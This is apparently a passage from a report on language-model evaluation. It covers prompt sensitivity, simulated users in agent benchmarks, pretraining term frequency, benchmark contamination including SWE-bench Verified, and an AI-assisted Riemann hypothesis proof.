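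Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from how the answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models with 12 differently worded prompts and scored the answers in two ways. One was traditional automatic scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options or looks for an answer in a fixed format. The other used a second language model to judge whether the answer was right. On a science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across prompts of 28 points under traditional scoring and 0.5 points with the model as judge. The ranking of four open models was also far more stable with the model as judge. On a mathematics benchmark with carefully written scoring rules, sensitivity was low under both methods.

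To check the judge, people graded 600 answers from each of six benchmarks, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's. But a stable average can hide variation on individual questions. In the same check, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73 percent of the questions. The wording changed the verdict on the other 27 percent, and that share was 48 percent on a benchmark of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence of stability, but the figures are less reassuring for someone who asks a question only once.

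Unusual formats can still cause large drops. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt, trying 30 options such as a line break, a comma or a hash sign. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, accuracy differed by 16 to 29 points between the best and worst characters for four open models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the difference was 45.6 points, from 33.0 percent with a question mark to 78.6 percent with an at sign. GPT-4o averaged 69.3 percent, so its lowest score was far from typical. The researchers deliberately kept their test procedure basic, and better scoring might have recovered some of the lost answers. Telling the model which character separates the examples raised average accuracy, in one case from 29.9 to 57.8 percent.

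More recently, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored between 36 and 67 percent on five legal classification tasks with a standard few-shot prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87 percent on all five. On a task where the researchers tried a simpler prompt without examples, GPT-5.4 got 143 of 154 cases right. Anyone who compared the models using only the standard prompt would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4.

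The most alarming recent figures should be read with more caution. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions from three benchmarks, using a language model to reword each question about 20 times on average. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of school mathematics problems as originally worded, but solved only 38.2 percent correctly in every version, including the original. That is a very strict standard. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all 20 for only 36 percent of problems. Language models also checked that the rewordings kept the same answer, and no person verified their work. In one example, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which could be the model's mistake or a flaw in the rewording.

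Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more correct answers than they gain from rewording. Much of this difference arises because a model that already scores 93.4 percent can gain at most 6.6 points.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more robust. Su and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was about as sensitive to the separating character as one with 8 billion. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that size, fine-tuning and solved examples all reduced sensitivity. But they measured sensitivity differently. They hid words in a question to estimate how each combination of words affected the model's answer, then measured how much those effects changed when the prompt changed slightly. The effects often changed even when the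 answer did not, so a high score need not mean that users see different answers.

More examples don't always help either. According to *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), the order of the examples matters less as more are added on simpler tasks, but it matters more on reasoning tasks where the examples include worked solutions.

Together, these studies support a narrower version of the 2021 finding. With current models and careful scoring, average accuracy usually varies by a few points at most across sensible prompts. Individual answers change more often than one would expect from the averages, and an odd format can still lower a score sharply.

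### When the user is a model too

An agent's test score can also depend on the model that simulates the user. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, a second language model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

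The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its simulated rate was 60 percent. Across all levels, the average gap from the simulated rate was 15.1 percentage points.

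Some of that gap is probably chance. With only five runs, a task can fail every time through bad luck, and such a task will tend to do better on any retest. Overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2 percent with people and 50 percent with simulated customers, the latter implied by how the tasks were selected.

The differences between groups are harder to explain that way, because everyone drew from the same tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulation was also less accurate for the Black speakers, with an average gap of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the white speakers. Differences between countries were not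 significant.

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), had similar results when it compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. They remain useful for quick, repeatable comparisons, but developers need to test with people before making claims about real customers.

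### From research to a product

Singh's company sells AI agents to retailers, so he now has a commercial stake in how people think about these problems. In February 2025 he told UC Irvine that he and his co-founders had been frustrated to see people "use one giant LLM to do everything for everyone", and that specializing models for particular uses makes it possible to "better control their behavior". Retailers want an agent to keep to their brand's voice and to legal limits on what it says, and he thinks a single model shared by all of them can't quite guarantee that. He also said that academic researchers had been working out how to evaluate language models for robustness and safety, and that "those ideas carry over into the company".

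Envive uses that background in its marketing. Its *Co-Founder Biography* calls Singh "synonymous with AI safety, reliability, and trust" and lists CheckList among his achievements. Envive also announced that it raised $15 million to develop shopping agents.

Singh offered no test results for the claim about control, but earlier work from his group supports part of it. *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* (2022) found that fine-tuning a model on a few examples greatly reduces the need to search for a good prompt. Fine-tuned models did about as well with no instructions or examples in the prompt as with carefully hand-written prompts. This suggests that specialized models depend less on how a prompt is worded. Separate tests would be needed to show whether a specialized shopping agent also stays within a retailer's legal limits.

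## Pretraining data, contamination and claims of reasoning

A model's score depends on its pretraining data as well as on the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* found that GPT-3 favors common words in its answers. Singh and his colleagues then studied whether the frequency of the words in the question also matters.

Pretraining data can raise a score in two ways that people often confuse. The first is contamination, which means that the data contained test questions or answers, so the model may simply recall them. For example, a model may correctly multiply 24 by 18 because "24 times 18 is 432" was in its data. The second is dependence on term frequency, which means that a model does better when the words or numbers in a question were common in the data, even if the question never appeared there. For example, a model may do better with 24 than with 23 because 24 is the more common number.

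A contamination check can miss a model's dependence on term frequency. OpenAI's researchers found that phrases like those in their arithmetic questions were rare in GPT-3's training data, and concluded that the model was probably not answering from memory. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, argued that this check was not enough, because much simpler patterns also affect the results.

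### Counting numbers in the Pile

Yasaman Razeghi, then a doctoral student at UC Irvine, led the study, and Singh was the last of its four authors. They needed models whose training data they could inspect, so they chose three from the research group EleutherAI, with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. All three were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text.

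The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits occurs in the Pile. They also counted how often certain terms, such as a number and a unit of time, occur within five words of each other.

Then they built 11 sets of questions. Two cover ordinary addition and multiplication, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Two more replace "plus" or "times" with "#", so the model has to infer the operation from the examples in the prompt. The other seven convert units of time, such as hours to minutes. The prompts contained up to 16 solved examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

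Finally, they ranked the terms by frequency and calculated the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

For multiplication, the gap is the difference in accuracy between questions that begin with the ten most common numbers and questions that begin with the ten least common. A model that multiplies equally well with any number would have a gap near zero.

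The table shows the results for the largest model, GPT-J-6B, with accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points. In the arithmetic tasks, frequency is how often the first number occurs. In the time conversions, it is how often the number occurs near its unit.

| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
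| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Addition written with "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 | 84.5 | 43.4 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A gap of 77.6 points in multiplication means that GPT-J was right at least 77.6 percent of the time with the most common numbers and at most 22.4 percent of the time with the least common. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, which GPT-J was trained on.

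Converting decades to years was the exception. The gap was 38.8 points with two examples, but it fell to 2.9 with four and to zero with eight. The zero is weak evidence, because accuracy with eight examples was 99.6 percent, and so few errors could not have produced a gap of more than about 4 points. The result with four examples is better evidence, because accuracy was 96.7 percent, which allowed a gap of up to 33 points. The researchers suggest that the model could generalize here because the task only requires adding a zero to the number.

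### From a gap to doubts about reasoning

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the two. They conclude that its reasoning is not robust, and that a reasoning score is hard to interpret without knowing what was in the pretraining data.

But the study shows only a correlation, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons. Many are small or round, and 7 times 10 takes fewer steps than 87 times 43 by almost any method. Size can't explain why 23 and 24 differ in difficulty, but they are only one pair. To test whether frequency is the cause, researchers could train the same model on texts that differ only in how often certain numbers occur. Razeghi and colleagues recommend such experiments and say they are "not making a causal claim".

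Even if frequency causes the gap, a model may still have partial skill. It could have learned a method that works for any number but make more mistakes with numbers it has seen less often. That would fit the addition results, where GPT-J was right 88.2 percent of the time despite a gap of 16.8 points. But a model that had only stored common sums would also show a gap, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

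The researchers also note that they tested only numerical tasks and counted only simple patterns, so the true effect of pretraining data could be larger. They say that a gap of zero may be necessary to demonstrate reasoning, a term they call "ill-defined", but would probably not be enough.

### The reception in April 2022

The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released an interview with Razeghi and Singh on April 7, 2022. Murray reports in *Machine Learning ‘Street Talk’ Podcast Features Reality Check*, an article for UC Irvine, that co-host Keith Duggar told them the paper "proves it's not doing reasoning". Machine Learning Street Talk went further in its description of the episode, *Yasaman Razeghi & Prof. Sameer Singh* (2022), saying that language models do well on reasoning tasks only "because they memorise the dataset". UC Irvine repeated that description on its website.

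The paper contains neither claim. Its abstract says that the results "raise the question" of how far models generalize beyond their pretraining data. The description also confuses term frequency with contamination, since the researchers counted how often numbers appeared in the Pile and did not check whether it contained their questions. Jeff Dean of Google described the result more accurately when he tweeted that arithmetic performance "is correlated with the training set term frequency".

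Still, parts of the paper can be read as making the stronger claim. According to the introduction, such a strong link with the frequency of single numbers "should not happen if the model is performing reasoning". Razeghi was more careful in Murray's article, where she described "serious concerns about the robustness of their reasoning capabilities". The article does not quote Singh. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, he claims that models reason better about common numbers, which concerns how well they reason rather than whether they do.

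### Looking for test questions in the data

Singh was also one of 13 co-authors on a study that looked for contamination directly. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching text in very large collections, and applied them to ten used to train models. They searched four of these, including the Pile, for the test questions of 82 datasets. They counted a question as contaminated if a single document contained all the parts of its input, such as both sentences when the task was to compare two.

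For 15 of the 82 datasets, at least 5 percent of the test questions appeared in one or more of the collections. RedPajama, built to reproduce the training data of Meta's Llama, was the most contaminated. It contained more than half of the test questions for eight of the 15 datasets, and every question from COPA, a test of cause and effect. Elazar and colleagues describe the other 67 datasets as not found.

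They call their figures an upper bound on exact copies. A document can contain a question without its answer, and a model may not remember everything in its training data. But a search for exact text misses paraphrases and translations, so a dataset that passes may still have leaked in another form.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) used a more compact index to extend this kind of search to 45.6 terabytes of text. It found non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks.

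### Detecting contamination from the model's behavior

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, collected 566 reports covering 91 datasets, some based on searches of training data and others on tests of models. They warn that differences between the methods make the results hard to compare.

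One test for contamination is a multiple-choice quiz. Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* shows a model an original test example and three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms. The model has to pick the original or answer "none of these". If it often picks the original, it has probably seen the text before.

Models also tend to prefer certain answer positions. To correct for this, Golchin and Surdeanu first give a quiz that contains only altered copies, then put the originals in positions that the model rarely chose. Their lowest estimate of contamination is

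(p − q) / (1 − q)

where p is how often the model picks a position when the original is there, and q is how often it picks the same position when the original is absent. If p is 60 percent and q is 15 percent, the estimate is 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53 percent. The method works on models that reveal nothing but their answers. However, an original may also read more naturally than a copy full of synonyms, and correcting for position does not remove that clue.

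Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use few-shot prompts to detect contamination. They measure how much probability a model gives to a text, then add another example from the same dataset to the prompt and measure again. The extra example usually raises this probability if the dataset is unfamiliar, but it adds little and can disrupt recall if the model has memorized the dataset. The contamination score is the share of texts for which the probability falls.

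In 99.9 percent of comparisons across 13 models with known training data, this score ranked a dataset the model was trained on above one it was not. The best of three older methods did so in 89.6 percent. But training on similar material can also raise the score, so a high score does not prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data.

### How much contamination changes scores and rankings

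A model may have seen a question without gaining anything from it. To measure the gain, Divyansh Singh (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *LeakScale* with 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. (Divyansh Singh, of the University of Florida, is not the subject of this report.) The right answer to each task depended on an invented fact that no model could work out from the question. One version of each model learned the facts for half of the tasks and a second version learned the other half, so for every task, one version had seen the answer and the other had not.

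Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a baseline of about 25 percent, which is what guessing would give. Rewording the questions barely changed the gain, which was 3.2 to 10.3 points. The size of these gains is a poor guide to the effect on real benchmarks, because it depends on how strongly the researcher applied the extra training and because real questions can be solved without inside knowledge. But the experiment does show that exposure can raise scores and that rewording a question does not reliably remove the advantage.

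Contamination distorts rankings less if it affects all the models to a similar degree. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original and paraphrased questions of four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. But a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions of a mathematics benchmark fell 17 places when the questions were paraphrased.

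The advantage a model gains from contamination can remain after paraphrasing, so this comparison could miss some contamination. But Xiao and Cheng also used newly written questions, and the correlation was still 0.972. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, including Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for current models, whose developers have had more time to include the benchmarks in training data or filter them out.

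### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The clearest recent example of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the project's name and a description of the problem, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 76 percent of the time. On problems from other popular projects, no model exceeded 53 percent. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded problems whose descriptions mentioned file paths or imports.

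The difference could have other causes. Some projects have more predictable file names, and people selected the Verified problems partly for their clear descriptions. More direct evidence comes from a test in which models saw only the code just before the part that needed fixing. Claude Opus 4 exactly reproduced at least one piece of the official solution for 31.6 percent of the problems, although it could have guessed some short pieces.

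OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's identification number.

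The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with less contamination, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

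None of this shows how much of a model's score comes from memory. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated this by disguising the projects. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the program does. For example, "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The tested models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most.

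The disguise might have just made the work harder, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to problems newer than the models. Success rates held steady, although the models needed more steps. This suggests that the models have real programming skill and that familiarity adds to their scores on the older problems. The test does not show whether the models remembered the solutions or just knew the projects well. Knowing the projects well would be closer to the dependence on familiar terms that Razeghi and colleagues studied.

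### What recent mathematics changes

The largest model in the 2022 study had about a thirtieth as many parameters as GPT-3. Since then, AI has solved problems whose solutions nobody had written down. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

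This refutes the claim that language models only memorize. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude learned existing mathematics from its training data, as mathematicians learn it from books and papers, but combining known methods into a valid proof of something new takes more than recall.

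The proof does not contradict the 2022 measurements, which concern much smaller models answering short questions. It also does not show that Claude works equally well with common and rare terms. Outsiders need access to a model's training data to calculate the gap between its performance on common terms and on rare ones.

The proof also doesn't weaken the advice to read scores alongside the training data. It shows what a model can achieve on one problem with an expert's help, while a benchmark score is supposed to estimate how often a model succeeds on a whole class of tasks. Remembered answers distort that estimate even if the model can also reason. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. When Chen and colleagues disguised the code, scores fell by at least 6 points, though they tested different models. When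 the training data is secret, the best substitute is to test a model on problems written after its release, as they did.
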